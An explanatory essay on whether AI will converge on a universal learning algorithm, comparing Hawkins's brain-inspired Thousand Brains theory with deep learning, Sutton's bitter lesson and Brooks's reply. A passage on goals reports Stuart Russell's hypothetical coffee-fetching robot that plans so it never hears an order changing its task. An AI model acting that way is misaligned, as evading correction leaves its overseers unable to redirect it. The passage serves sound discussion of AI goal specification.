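# Specialised or universal algorithms: the dispute between brain-inspired AI and deep learning

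## What is in dispute, and the terms it uses

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether the field is heading towards many systems, each built for one kind of task, or towards one learning algorithm that can master any task. A learning algorithm is the procedure that turns data into a trained system. Some who expect a universal algorithm think engineers will have to copy it from the brain. They regard deep learning, the method behind today's language models and image recognisers, as a specialised dead end. Others think deep learning is already the universal method. A third group expects specialised systems to prevail, regardless of the algorithm used to train them, because limited resources achieve more when they are concentrated on one task than when they are divided among many.

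The dispute is almost as old as AI. *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), a panel report from AI100, a long-running Stanford study of the field, treats it as AI's version of psychology's nature-nurture question. In this analogy, nature is a solution that experts engineer in advance for a particular problem, and nurture is one that a machine learns from data by a general-purpose method. The panel's own answer was "somewhere in between". It described the field as swinging back and forth. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell tried to build general-purpose problem solvers in the 1960s and 1970s, expert systems full of hand-coded knowledge overtook them in the 1980s, and larger data sets and faster processors put general-purpose learning ahead again in the 2010s.

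People in the field often call such a swing a paradigm shift, meaning that a method built on different principles replaces the dominant one. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, applies the phrase to the arrival of pre-trained models such as GPT and says this turned AI from an application into a general-purpose technology.

The nature-and-nurture analogy pairs "general" with "learned" and "specialised" with "engineered by hand", but this pairing often fails. For example, a network trained only on proteins gets its abilities from learning, yet it is as specialised as any expert system. Some terms need defining to show where the pairing fails.

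### Neural networks and the neocortex

Deep learning means training many-layered artificial neural networks by adjusting their connection weights to reduce error. Each layer is made of simple units, and each connection between units has a weight, which is an adjustable number. A unit multiplies each signal from the previous layer by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and passes on a simple function of the total. During training, a program feeds the network an example and computes the loss L, a single number that measures how far the output is from the desired one. It then uses calculus to work out how L would change if each weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss (w becomes w − η ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step). The program repeats this cycle over a very large number of examples.

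That update rule stays the same whether the examples are photographs, protein sequences or sentences. Engineers change the data, the loss and the architecture (the pattern of connections between units) to suit each application. An architecture carries an inductive bias, a set of assumptions that favour some explanations of the data over others. For instance, a convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, which builds in the assumption that an edge looks much the same wherever it appears.

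The neocortex is the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain, central to perception, language and planning. Jeff Hawkins co-founded the handheld-computer company Palm and later the brain-research company Numenta. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 281*, he says the neocortex is the size of a large dinner napkin, two or three millimetres thick, and makes up about 70% of the volume of a human brain. Its layers differ in the types and densities of their cells. Neuroscientists also group its neurons into cortical columns, which run at right angles to the layers. *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay, 2025) gives their width as roughly 300 to 600 micrometres. All the neurons in a column respond to input from the same small sensory area, such as a spot on the retina or part of a fingertip.

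Vernon Mountcastle, a leading twentieth-century neuroscientist, noticed that this circuitry looks very similar in regions that do very different jobs, and he proposed that the neocortex is one computational unit repeated many times. The hypothesis that follows, called cortical uniformity, is that all regions of the neocortex run roughly the same learning algorithm. Its supporters do not always call it a hypothesis. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) lists the common algorithm among the most important discoveries about the brain, but a year later the same three researchers wrote that Mountcastle "hypothesized" it. The later wording is safer. Hawkins himself grants that evolution has adjusted the circuit from place to place, citing extra machinery in the visual cortex of primates that dogs, cats and rats lack.

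According to the rival hypothesis, evolved modularity, the mind consists largely of innate mechanisms, each of which evolved to solve one kind of problem, such as recognising faces or detecting cheats.

### What "universal" means

A system is specialised if its design, data or training is aimed at a single task or a narrow family of tasks. "Universal" is harder to define, because people use it for requirements of very different strength.

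Hawkins sets a fairly modest standard for universality. In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins (2021) describes a universal machine as something like a person, able to learn to do many things without erasing its memory and starting over. He knows that mathematicians have proved some problems unsolvable even in principle, but considers this too theoretical to matter for his purposes. Clay and colleagues say explicitly that their system should be able to do anything the neocortex can do. They are content to leave multiplying arbitrarily large numbers to calculators and predicting protein structure to deep learning.

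Universal intelligence is the most demanding standard. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined it in 2007 as a measure of success over all computable environments, and no human comes near it. The gap between this standard and the human one led to a public quarrel in December 2025, which The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, had said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that humans only seem general to themselves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis describes a general system as one whose architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considers both human brains and today's large AI models approximations to such a system.

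Hassabis and LeCun disagree less than their tone suggests. Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree around the problems it learns from. LeCun co-wrote a reply, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which leaves open whether brains are general in Hassabis's theoretical sense. It argues that people, with finite memory, time and attention, handle only a small fraction of the possible problems. Both sides also cite the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that no learning or search method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight.

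For this dispute, a universal learning algorithm is usefully defined as a single procedure that can learn skills in very many unrelated domains without being redesigned for each. It need not work in every computable environment. Gradient descent trains both Go programs and chatbots, but engineers have often changed the architecture and the loss function. Whether deep learning meets the standard depends partly on whether those changes count as redesigning the procedure.

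### The algorithm, the trained system and the built-in knowledge

When someone calls an AI system specialised, they may mean the algorithm that trained it, the range of things the finished system can do, or how much knowledge of the domain its designers wrote into it. These properties vary independently, as the three kinds of system in the table show. AlphaFold, in the second row, is DeepMind's network for predicting protein shapes.

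| System | Breadth of the learning algorithm | Breadth of the finished system | Domain knowledge from its designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written chess program | Little or no learning; programmers wrote the system directly | Chess only | Much: the rules, and a formula for scoring positions |
| AlphaFold | Broad: gradient descent, which also trains networks for speech, images and text | Protein structure only | Some: an architecture and a training scheme designed for proteins |
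| Large language model | Broad: gradient descent again | Very many tasks that people can put into words | Little about any one subject; an architecture that suits text |

People argue most often over the chess row. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), notes that learning played no big part in it. He counts the match as a victory for general methods, since search works in any game with definite moves. Many chess programmers of the time said that brute force was not a general strategy. The finished program could only play chess, so whether it counts as general or specialised depends on whether one judges its method or its abilities.

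AlphaFold and language models use the same learning rule, but language models can do a much wider range of tasks. A language model is a generalist model, which means a single trained model that people use for many unrelated tasks. This range comes from the data and the training objective rather than the learning rule. A language model's objective is mostly to predict the next piece of text.

Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish domain knowledge from domain specialisation, the last two columns of the table. For a protein predictor, domain knowledge is what its designers know about proteins, and domain specialisation is the decision to train it only on proteins. They expect growing computation to make the knowledge less necessary, but they expect specialisation to remain useful. If they are right, a future protein predictor could contain almost no biochemistry from its designers and still be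 a specialist. Researchers can measure how much a piece of built-in knowledge contributes with an ablation, which removes one part of a system and records how much performance falls. Such an ablation does not show whether training on a broader range of data would have helped or hurt.

Hawkins's case against calling neural networks universal shows how the confusion arises. He writes in *A Thousand Brains* that some researchers call neural networks universal because engineers can train one to play Go or to drive a car. He objects that the same network cannot do both. That objection is about the trained system, so it does not contradict the researchers' claim about the learning algorithm. His other complaint, that engineers have to tweak the networks for each new task, does concern the algorithm. The objection about the trained system has become partly outdated since 2021, because a single language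 model can now write code, translate and answer medical questions with one set of weights, which is more breadth than Hawkins allowed for. He also requires that a machine keep learning after deployment without losing what it knew, and a model can have this breadth without being able to do that.

### Two axes, and who stands where

The dispute involves two questions, where a design comes from (brain-inspired or deep learning) and what it covers (universal or specialised), and answering one does not settle the other.

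Brain-inspired AI is AI whose designers deliberately modelled its learning rule, architecture or hardware on findings about brains. The artificial neurons used in deep learning also owe something to biology, but engineers adopted gradient descent because it reduces error, not because of any finding about how brains learn. The difference is one of degree. Monty, the Thousand Brains Project's first system, is based on the idea of repeated columns, but Clay and colleagues do not simulate the electrical spikes of real neurons, and they currently store its models of objects as explicit graphs in three-dimensional coordinates. They say they will depart from the neuroscience wherever an engineering solution works better.

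Hawkins's approach is both brain-inspired and universal. He theorises that every cortical column learns models of whole objects through movement, and he expects machines built on that principle to displace dedicated AI systems, much as general-purpose computers displaced single-purpose ones.

Sutton agrees that the winning method will be general, but he rejects most of the rest of that view. His "bitter lesson" is that general methods that exploit growing computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a domain. The general methods he names are search and learning, a wider category than deep learning. He lists simple ways of thinking about space and objects among the things designers should not build in, whereas Hawkins and his colleagues build in reference frames, which are explicit coordinate systems for locating the parts of objects.

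Hassabis also belongs on the engineered and universal side, mainly because of what his company builds, since his quarrel with LeCun was not about whether AI should imitate the brain. Although he defends generality, Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026 he called today's systems "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence.

LeCun and his co-authors take the specialised side without opposing deep learning. They favour self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from the structure of unlabelled data, and world models, which predict how a situation will develop so that a system can plan. Engineers usually build both with neural networks. The paper rejects the idea of a single architecture as "one paradigm to rule them all", partly because of negative transfer, in which training on one task worsens performance on another. The "specialised" label fits less well with the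 paper's stated goal of "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, because whatever produces such adaptation will need to be a very broad learner. The paper defends specialisation most clearly in trained systems and architectures, and much less clearly in the learning itself.

Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue for evolved modularity, the view that the brain is a collection of specialised mechanisms. Their claim is about minds rather than engineering, but it contradicts Hawkins's premise. If they are right, a faithful copy of the brain would be one too, and brain-inspired AI would fall on the specialised side of the dispute. The claim has less force against Sutton. An engineer could accept it and still expect one learning algorithm to serve for everything, since the pressures that shaped an ancestral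 brain need not constrain a machine that people train on purpose.

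## The case that the brain holds one universal learning algorithm

Hawkins expects engineers to build a universal learning machine because he thinks evolution has already produced one. He made the argument in *On Intelligence* (2004) and extended it in *A Thousand Brains*. He argues that the neocortex repeats one circuit and so probably runs one algorithm, which engineers can understand and copy without copying the rest of the brain. He concludes that the copy should eventually displace deep learning, which works differently and yields narrower machines. The early steps can be true without the later ones, and some of Hawkins's most sympathetic readers accept the start of the argument but reject the end.

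### From one circuit to one algorithm

In 1978, Mountcastle suggested that the areas of the neocortex that handle sight, touch, language and movement differ mainly in what they connect to, rather than in their machinery. On his view a patch of neocortex handles vision because its input comes from the eyes, and it would have handled touch if its input had come from the skin. Experimenters later tested this idea by rerouting sensory nerves in young animals.

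In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Jeff Hawkins* (2021), Hawkins says the cortex has about 150,000 repeated units, called columns, with around 100,000 neurons in each. Subutai Ahmad, the chief technology officer of Numenta, gives lower figures in the Microsoft Research podcast *Will machines ever be intelligent?* (Burger, Ahmad and Fusi), with roughly 100,000 columns of perhaps 50,000 neurons. Hawkins's figures imply a total of 15 billion neurons, and Ahmad's imply 5 billion. Columns are hard to count because, as Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, notes in *Jeff Hawkins on neuromorphic AGI within 20 years* (2019), there is no sharp line between one and the next.

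Similar circuitry alone would not show that every region computes the same thing. A phone's memory and processor are both made of transistors, but they do different jobs because they are wired differently. Hawkins therefore also cites the human neocortex's expansion within a few million years, which he considers too short for several complex abilities to evolve but long enough for evolution to add copies of an existing part. Ahmad adds that a mouse's columns closely resemble a person's, though the human ones are bigger. People also learn skills that no distant ancestor had, such as programming computers, so they cannot have evolved a special mechanism for those skills.

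The argument from new skills is the strongest. It shows that some human learning is general, whatever the anatomy turns out to be, but not that a single mechanism does all of it, since several older mechanisms working together might also learn to program. The argument from speed is weaker because evolution could have changed the connections between regions, or given those regions different starting points, while it was adding columns.

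Hawkins leaves some room for innate knowledge. He told Fridman that the algorithm is universal because it assumes no prior knowledge about what it is learning, but he also said that language is "sort of built into our brains" and that a newborn is not a blank slate. Byrnes found the same tension in the theory, since it is unclear where people's instincts about physics, living things and language are located if the neocortex is uniform. They might lie in the connections between columns or outside the neocortex.

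Even a single algorithm would be of little use to engineers if it were too complicated to understand. Hawkins answers that most of the brain's complexity lies in what it has learned. A psychologist could spend a career studying how an adult neocortex handles speech sounds, but an engineer who had the learning algorithm could let it learn to do this from data. Byrnes agrees, and adds that an algorithm that can learn to parse a visual scene, put on a shoe and design a rocket engine has to rest on simple, general principles, such as that things often consist of other things, or that what has happened once is likely to happen again. This is plausible, but it assumes the conclusion of the previous step, that one algorithm does all three.

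### How a column could learn a cup

In *On Intelligence*, Hawkins proposed that prediction is central to how the brain works, and that the neocortex stores memories and uses them to predict what will come next. Baker calls this theory the memory-prediction framework in *Emerging Tech*. Doug Burger of Microsoft Research remembers an example from the book. A man repairs an uneven step on his basement stairs, forgets about it and nearly falls the next time he goes down. By the fourth trip he no longer notices the change. His brain had been unconsciously predicting the height of every step, and it learned when a prediction failed.

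The later theory describes what a column needs to make such predictions. Hawkins arrived at it by imagining a finger about to touch a ceramic coffee cup. The side, rim and base feel different, so a correct prediction depends on where the fingertip is relative to the cup. Its position relative to the body is not enough, because the cup may have moved. The column that receives signals from the fingertip must therefore track the fingertip's location in a reference frame attached to the cup.

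Older parts of the mammalian brain, the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex, already do something like this for rooms and landscapes. Grid cells in the entorhinal cortex fire in repeating patterns as an animal moves about. Byrnes gives a simplified one-dimensional example with three groups of grid cells, containing 9, 10 and 11 neurons. One neuron in each group is active at a time, and a step to the right activates the next one, returning to the first after the last. The remainders after dividing the animal's position by 9, 10 and 11 identify the active neurons. Position 25 gives the code (7, 5, 3), and one step to the right gives (8, 6, 4). Because 9, 10 and 11 share no common factor, the code does not repeat until position 990. Thirty neurons can therefore mark 990 places, and a few more groups would allow vastly more.

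Hawkins conjectures that evolution made this mapping machinery more compact and general, producing the cortical column, and then copied the column. Columns would map objects such as coffee cups the way the older machinery maps rooms. He also proposes "displacement cells", which represent the offset between two reference frames, such as the position of a printed logo on the side of a cup. These cells would let a column store the logo once and attach it to other objects.

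Suppose someone reaches into a box without looking, and the box holds a cup with a handle. The theory gives roughly this sequence:

1. The index finger meets a smooth, curved wall. Its column has learned models of many objects, and several fit the sensation, including a cup, a drinking glass and a vase.
2. The finger slides upwards. Signals about the movement shift the column's estimate of where the finger is on each candidate, and each model now predicts a different sensation. The finger reaches a rim sooner than it would on the vase, which leaves the cup and the glass.
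3. The thumb has meanwhile touched a handle. Its column's candidates are a cup, a jug and a saucepan.
4. Long-range connections between the columns let them settle on an object consistent with all their inputs. Hawkins calls this voting. Only the cup is on both lists.
5. The columns then predict what each finger will feel next. If the rim has an unexpected chip in it, the prediction fails and the models change.

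One finger could identify the cup without voting, but it would need more movements. Vision would work the same way, with patches of the retina in place of fingertips. Hawkins thinks people are conscious only of the outcome of the vote, and that this is why they perceive one stable cup although their eyes jump about three times a second.

The theory also covers how neurons carry out the steps. In Byrnes's account of Hawkins's papers, only the few hundred synapses (connections from other neurons) close to a neuron's cell body can make it fire. The rest, about 95%, lie far out on its branches. When some 10 to 40 neighbouring synapses on a branch are active together, they produce a small internal spike that primes the neuron without firing it. If the expected input then arrives, the primed neuron fires slightly earlier than its neighbours and suppresses them. The internal spike is therefore the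 prediction, and each cluster of synapses can learn a different prediction.

A column can hold several candidates at once because each one activates only a small share of its neurons. If each pattern uses 200 neurons out of 10,000, two patterns chosen at random will share about four on average (200 × 200 / 10,000). Several patterns can therefore be active together and still be easy to tell apart, so activating "cup" and "glass" together does not produce the pattern for a third object.

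This is a detailed account of how an animal could learn physical objects, but a mechanism that applies only to things in space would be specialised. Hawkins's case for a universal algorithm therefore depends on his further claim that the neocortex uses the same reference frames for mathematics, politics and language, and that thinking is a kind of movement through them. Byrnes found this part of the theory sketchier than the rest. It is easy to say what "two centimetres above the handle" means, but hard to say where an idea would be located within democracy, or which movement leads from it to the next idea.

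Engineers might also have no reason to copy it. Byrnes suspected that grid and displacement cells are ingenious workarounds for the limits of biology. A computer can store three-dimensional coordinates directly and add two of them in one operation. He was less sure about the thousands of separate models. A single shared model might be tidier, but merging the separate models may be impossible if the columns' concepts do not line up neatly.

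### Why Hawkins sets deep learning apart

When Hawkins described evolution copying one successful element many times, Fridman said it sounded like the progress of deep learning. Hawkins replied that a deep network needs all its parts to do anything, whereas each column is a complete learning system. Ahmad makes a similar contrast with the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer passes its input up through successive layers to a single internal representation, from which it produces the next piece of text. On the Thousand Brains account, the brain has thousands of such representations, all active at once, and none is at the top.

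Ahmad also stresses that brains learn all the time. He cites a study of adult mice in which about 30% of the synapses in one brain area disappeared within four days and a similar number formed. Most of the changes involved weak connections. He infers that the brain constantly makes speculative connections and keeps those that prove useful. Training a deep network usually means changing the strengths of existing connections, and developers normally stop training it before release.

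These differences are real, but they do not show that deep learning is specialised. The case for that rests on what Hawkins thinks the networks learn. After the release of ChatGPT, he told Sima in *‘AI will not destroy humanity’* that chatbots have learned only the statistics of text, and he counted them among "more limited forms of AI". He argued that human knowledge comes from moving about, touching things and seeing what happens, and that without this a chatbot would get better at mimicking language but its understanding would stay limited.

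Hawkins objects to learning without movement, not to prediction, which both kinds of system use. During a language model's training, a large error changes the weights more than a small one, much as a surprise changes a cortical column. But Hawkins defines movement broadly. He told Fridman that a program moving through the internet by following links would count as a sensorimotor system. Software agents built on language models now do this, so they can move in his sense. They still differ from his proposal because they have no explicit reference frames and seldom update their weights as they go.

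According to *Background*, a set of Montana State University course notes on Hawkins's *On Intelligence*, the book also claims that outward behaviour cannot measure understanding, which depends on how a brain remembers things and uses its memories to predict. Hawkins could therefore deny that a chatbot understood anything even if it passed every examination. That may be a reasonable position about understanding, but it is less helpful for predicting which machines people will build, because people choose machines largely for what they can do.

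Byrnes also caught a plainer mistake in Hawkins's suggestion that a deep network trained to classify images could not learn a new category without starting from scratch. Engineers routinely add categories by fine-tuning, or training an existing network a little further on new examples. Fine-tuning can make the network worse at what it has already learned, so a weaker version of Hawkins's complaint about forgetting still holds.

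Hawkins's influence extends well beyond brain-inspired AI. Andrew Ng, a leading figure in deep learning, has said that Hawkins helped convince him as a young professor that a simple learning algorithm, scaled up, could reach human-level intelligence, although Ng went on to scale up the kind of algorithm that Hawkins rejects.

### What a child and 20 watts are supposed to prove

People who want to copy the brain often argue that it must have a better algorithm because it learns so much from so little data and energy. A child hears about 100 million words, or fewer, by the early teens. Developers train large language models on trillions, at least ten thousand times as many. An adult brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in twenty years, far less than it takes to train a leading model. Burger and Ahmad give lower figures of 10 to 12 watts, though Burger's is for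 the neocortex alone.

Ahmad attributes much of the brain's efficiency to sparsity. Perhaps 1% of the neurons in a region are active at a given moment, and perhaps 1% of the possible connections between them exist. Together, these figures mean the brain uses about one ten-thousandth of what a fully connected, fully active network of the same size would use. The brain also spreads its resources unevenly, with many more columns for a fingertip than for the same area of the back. Nicolò Fusi, the third speaker in the discussion, contrasts this with standard language models, which put every word through the same number of layers whether it completes a stock phrase or answers a hard mathematical question.

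The energy comparison mixes up algorithms and hardware. Conventional chips use much of their power moving data between memory and processor, and a better learning rule would not change that. In the brain, the same tissue does both jobs. A company can also train a model once and serve millions of people with it, whereas every brain has to learn for itself. Deep learning can also use sparsity. Hawkins himself told Sima that Numenta had developed technology to make language models cheaper and reduce their power use, which suggests that engineers can adopt some of the brain's ways of saving energy without switching to its algorithm.

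The comparison of data counts only words, which leaves out a child's years of sight, sound and touch. But blind children also learn to talk from modest amounts of speech, so the omission of sight cannot explain the whole gap. Another possible explanation is that evolution has given children useful assumptions about objects, people and language. This would weaken Hawkins's case, because the more a child's quick learning depends on built-in assumptions, the less evidence it provides for a universal algorithm and the closer his position comes to evolved modularity.

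### The comparison with computers

The South China Morning Post's review *In A Thousand Brains, Jeff Hawkins presents his theory of intelligence* traces Hawkins's comparison with general-purpose computers back to Alan Turing. Early calculating machines each did one job, such as predicting tides or tabulating a census. In 1936 Turing described a universal machine that could do the work of any other machine, given a description of it. Computers built on this principle replaced most of the single-purpose devices. Hawkins told Fridman that a toaster's chip and a cloud server run on the same principle, and that the cortical column provides a similarly general principle for learning.

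Universal computers won even though they were rarely the fastest machines for a particular job, because a manufacturer could spread the cost of one design over every use and a customer with a new problem needed only a new program. But a specialised chip pays for itself when the saving on each calculation, multiplied by the number of calculations, exceeds the cost of designing it. Graphics passed that point in the 1990s, when graphics processors became common, and neural networks passed it later. The computers that train today's AI models depend on graphics processors and on chips designed for neural network arithmetic.

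Specialised hardware also carries the risk that the job may change, which general-purpose computers largely avoid. Burger's team at Microsoft was building hardware to speed up recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, when the transformer appeared in 2017. Transformers handle many steps in parallel and so suited graphics processors much better. Fusi believes recurrent networks could have learned well enough from the same data, and that transformers prevailed largely because they used the available machines so efficiently. If he is right, specialised hardware helped decide which general method won.

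The history of computing therefore supports a mixture, and how it applies to AI depends on what counts as the machine and what counts as the program. If the learning algorithm is the machine and the training data are the program, computing offers a precedent for using one algorithm everywhere, but not for using one trained system everywhere. A laptop is universal, but most programs on it do one kind of thing, and a protein predictor trained by gradient descent would be equivalent to one of those programs, such as a spreadsheet. If instead the trained model is the machine and the user's instructions are the program, a large language model looks much like the universal machine, and Hawkins would have to explain why deep learning produced it first.

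The analogy also makes Hawkins's claim seem more certain than it is. Turing proved that his universal machine can carry out any computation that any other such machine can, given enough time and memory, but no one has proved anything comparable about cortical columns. A computer follows exact instructions, while a learner has to guess a rule from limited examples, and its guesses depend on its inductive bias. Reference frames are one such bias. They should help wherever the world is arranged like a space but may hinder learning elsewhere, whereas a computer still gets the right result when it runs a program slowly.

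### Goals and the rest of the brain

Hawkins is confident that scientists can understand the neocortex separately from the emotions and drives that influence it. He compares it to a map, which can show how to reach a place but has no desire to go there. He says goals come from the "old brain", which humans share in broad outline with other animals. He describes a crocodile's brain as roughly a human brain without a proper neocortex. On this account, an engineer could build an artificial neocortex without hunger, fear or the desire to survive.

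Byrnes accepts the general idea but thinks the division into old and new brain is bad biology. Birds and crocodiles have a well-developed pallium, which is related to the neocortex, so the neocortex is not a recent addition that reptiles lack. Some evidence suggests that the circuits of the two structures are similar, although the cells are arranged differently. Supposedly old structures, such as the cerebellum and the thalamus, also grew a great deal during human evolution. The thalamus and the basal ganglia are involved in the same high-level abilities as the neocortex.

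Byrnes therefore divides the brain by how each part gets its abilities. The part he calls the learning subsystem is about as useful at birth as a neural network with random weights, and it improves with experience. It includes the neocortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala and parts of the basal ganglia, thalamus and cerebellum. The steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and the brainstem, has innate machinery that rewards some outcomes and punishes others. Byrnes's version keeps Hawkins's general-purpose learner without depending on the claim that only mammals have one. It also gives evolved modularity a limited role, because the steering subsystem contains many mechanisms that evolved for particular purposes.

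A universal learner would therefore be only part of a useful machine. Hawkins agrees that someone has to supply the goals. A smart car, in his example, will not work out for itself that it ought to care about driving. He regards supplying them as ordinary product design, like making a car brake automatically before a collision, but Byrnes regards it as an unsolved problem. Byrnes imagines a robot sent to build a colony on Mars. Its learning part proposes plans, and a simpler part, which he calls the judge, approves or rejects them. The robot needs lubricant for a gear in a machine that will produce oxygen for the colony. The judge has no concept of lubricant, so it has to learn that certain patterns of activity in the learning part are good because they lead to other patterns it already rates highly. Errors can enter when engineers write the original goal, and again when the judge extends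 its ratings from one pattern to the next.

Hawkins doubts that a machine would resist new orders unless someone designed it to. Byrnes answers with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee will predict that an order to fetch tea instead would stop the coffee from arriving. The part of the robot that judges plans still rates them by whether the coffee arrives, so it will favour a plan in which the robot never hears the order. Better goals might prevent this, but Byrnes does not think anyone knows how to specify them reliably. The example assumes that the robot predicts the orders it will receive and plans around them, which a system built only to answer questions might not do.

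Byrnes once hoped for such a system, one that learns without any rewards, and his reasons for giving up the idea are relevant to language models. In 2021 he took GPT-3 as evidence that an algorithm simple enough for people to understand could learn grammar, meaning and a good deal about the world. This supported Hawkins's general expectation, although Hawkins disliked the technology. However, Byrnes doubted that learning to predict would be enough for hard problems. He argued that people learn to break a problem into parts, brainstorm and abandon dead ends because these habits are rewarded. A system trained only to predict gets no such signal. Developers have since added reinforcement learning to the training of language models, rewarding them for reasoning that reaches correct answers, which supplies at least part of what he thought was missing. Nevertheless, in 2025 Byrnes still expected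 language models to fall short of human-level general intelligence and a different algorithm, closer to the brain's, to reach it.

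## The case that deep learning is already the universal method

Byrnes and Hawkins both expect the universal algorithm to resemble the brain's, but many people who build AI systems think they already have it. They think gradient descent on a large neural network will learn almost anything the data contain, and most of the remaining work is to supply more data, larger networks and more computation. They often cite Sutton's bitter lesson in support, although Sutton now thinks language models may be an example of what it warns against.

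### Four defeats for built-in knowledge

Sutton bases the lesson on four fields in which programs built on researchers' own understanding later lost to programs that used more computation. In chess, most researchers had tried to capture the game's special structure, and they were dismayed when deep search on special hardware beat Kasparov. The same pattern appeared in Go about twenty years later. Programmers had put enormous effort into avoiding search by exploiting features of the game, and Sutton says this work proved irrelevant, or worse, once others applied search at scale. The winning programs also played against themselves to learn a value function, an estimate of how promising each position is.

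In the 1970s, the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states and use statistics to work out which states best explain a recording. The statistical methods won, and deep learning later relied even less on built-in knowledge. In computer vision, early programs looked for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed descriptions of small image patches. Deep networks replaced all of these and kept little built-in structure beyond convolution.

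Sutton sees one pattern in all four cases. Built-in knowledge helps at first and pleases the researcher, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from people who scale up search and learning.

Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, but too slowly for researchers to notice within a single project. Suppose the computation a dollar buys doubles every eighteen months, which is about tenfold in five years. If expert knowledge improves a program as much as ten times the computation would, its advantage lasts about five years. Hand-built programs also benefit from cheaper computation, so Sutton's argument needs the further premise that programs with built-in knowledge benefit less. He argues that such knowledge complicates programs in ways that make them harder to scale, and that working on it takes researchers' time away from general methods. He also thinks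 the world is too complex for anyone to write down, so designers should build in only the means of discovering it.

In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Sutton called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said it need not hold for the next seventy years. His four cases are also thin evidence, since he chose them himself. The encyclopaedia article *Bitter lesson* describes two wider checks. One examined twenty years of papers from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, and found that the field had closely followed the lesson's principles. The other compared improvements to actor-critic algorithms, a family of reinforcement learning methods, and found that general techniques for stabilising gradient-based learning beat those designed specifically for reinforcement learning. The CVPR result may partly reflect fashion,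 since it concerns what researchers chose to work on. The actor-critic result is a direct comparison, but it covers only one family of methods.

The lesson favours search and learning in general, including methods such as hidden Markov models that are not neural networks. Someone who accepts it can therefore still expect another method to overtake deep learning if that method uses computation better. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said that AI needs "fancy algorithms", provided they scale with computation. He added that prior knowledge and learning have conflicted in practice, though they need not.

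### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that researchers had moved the human contribution elsewhere and then stopped counting it. People design convolutional networks to recognise an object anywhere in the frame. Brooks thought making a network learn this for itself would raise the cost of training by many orders of magnitude.

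Brooks made the same point about data with the example of a stop sign. A network trained for autonomous driving mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People do not make this mistake, he wrote, because they know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. They also have colour constancy, the ability to see an object's colour as stable when the light changes. The network did not have this ability built in and had not learned it from tens of millions of training images. Engineers could assemble and label a larger set of images to teach it, but Brooks thought this would build in knowledge just as much as writing a colour-constancy stage by hand.

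People also choose an architecture and a training regime for each problem, and they design chips around particular network structures. Brooks wanted researchers to count all the resources a method uses, including energy. He estimated that the computers in a self-driving car use about 2,500 watts, more than a hundred times what a human brain uses, and noted that the growth in computation per chip was slowing.

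Brooks was right about where much of the work went, but people do not have to repeat all of it for each task. A colour-constancy stage helps only with colour, whereas a convolutional layer works on street scenes and X-rays, and on speech once an engineer has turned the sound into a picture of its frequencies. Replacing a component that serves one task with a component that serves many makes a method more general, even if both took the same effort to design.

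Later work also tested his prediction about convolution. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts a picture into small squares and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. Unlike a convolutional network, it has no built-in filter that slides across the image. With about 1.3 million training images it did a few percentage points worse than comparable convolutional networks. After training on about 300 million it matched or beat the best of them, and needed less computation to train. The built-in filter therefore helped mainly when data were scarce, as Sutton would expect. But few organisations owned 300 million labelled images, which supports Brooks's complaint that this kind of research was becoming too expensive for universities.

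His worry about chips now looks less justified, since the same graphics processors train networks for text, images and proteins. The slowdown in chip improvement is a more serious problem for Sutton's explanation. AI companies have made up for it partly by buying far more chips, so some of the growth in computation has come from larger budgets, which cannot keep growing indefinitely.

The first reader to comment on Brooks's post thought both men were right. In this reader's view, researchers need to build in assumptions that exclude wrong solutions without excluding right ones, and it is not obvious how.

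### Cannell's universal learning machine

If every design choice counts as built-in knowledge, then no learner is free of it, and what matters is how much it needs. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (Cannell, 2015), an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell defines a learner by what it has before any experience:

- a prior, which makes some internal models or programs more likely than others at the start (a form of inductive bias);
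- a utility function, which rates outcomes and so supplies the reward;
- a learning procedure, which revises the internal program as observations arrive.

The machine learns everything that is not in its prior. Cannell expects the prior to take up very few bits compared with what the machine eventually learns. An untrained machine would consist of a short piece of learning code and storage filled with noise.

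Modern networks fit this description. The weights of a 70-billion-weight language model take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, whereas the code that defines the architecture and the training procedure can fit in less than a megabyte. However, the number of bits is a poor measure of importance. The instruction to use convolution takes a line or two of code, but it greatly changes how much a network can learn from a million images.

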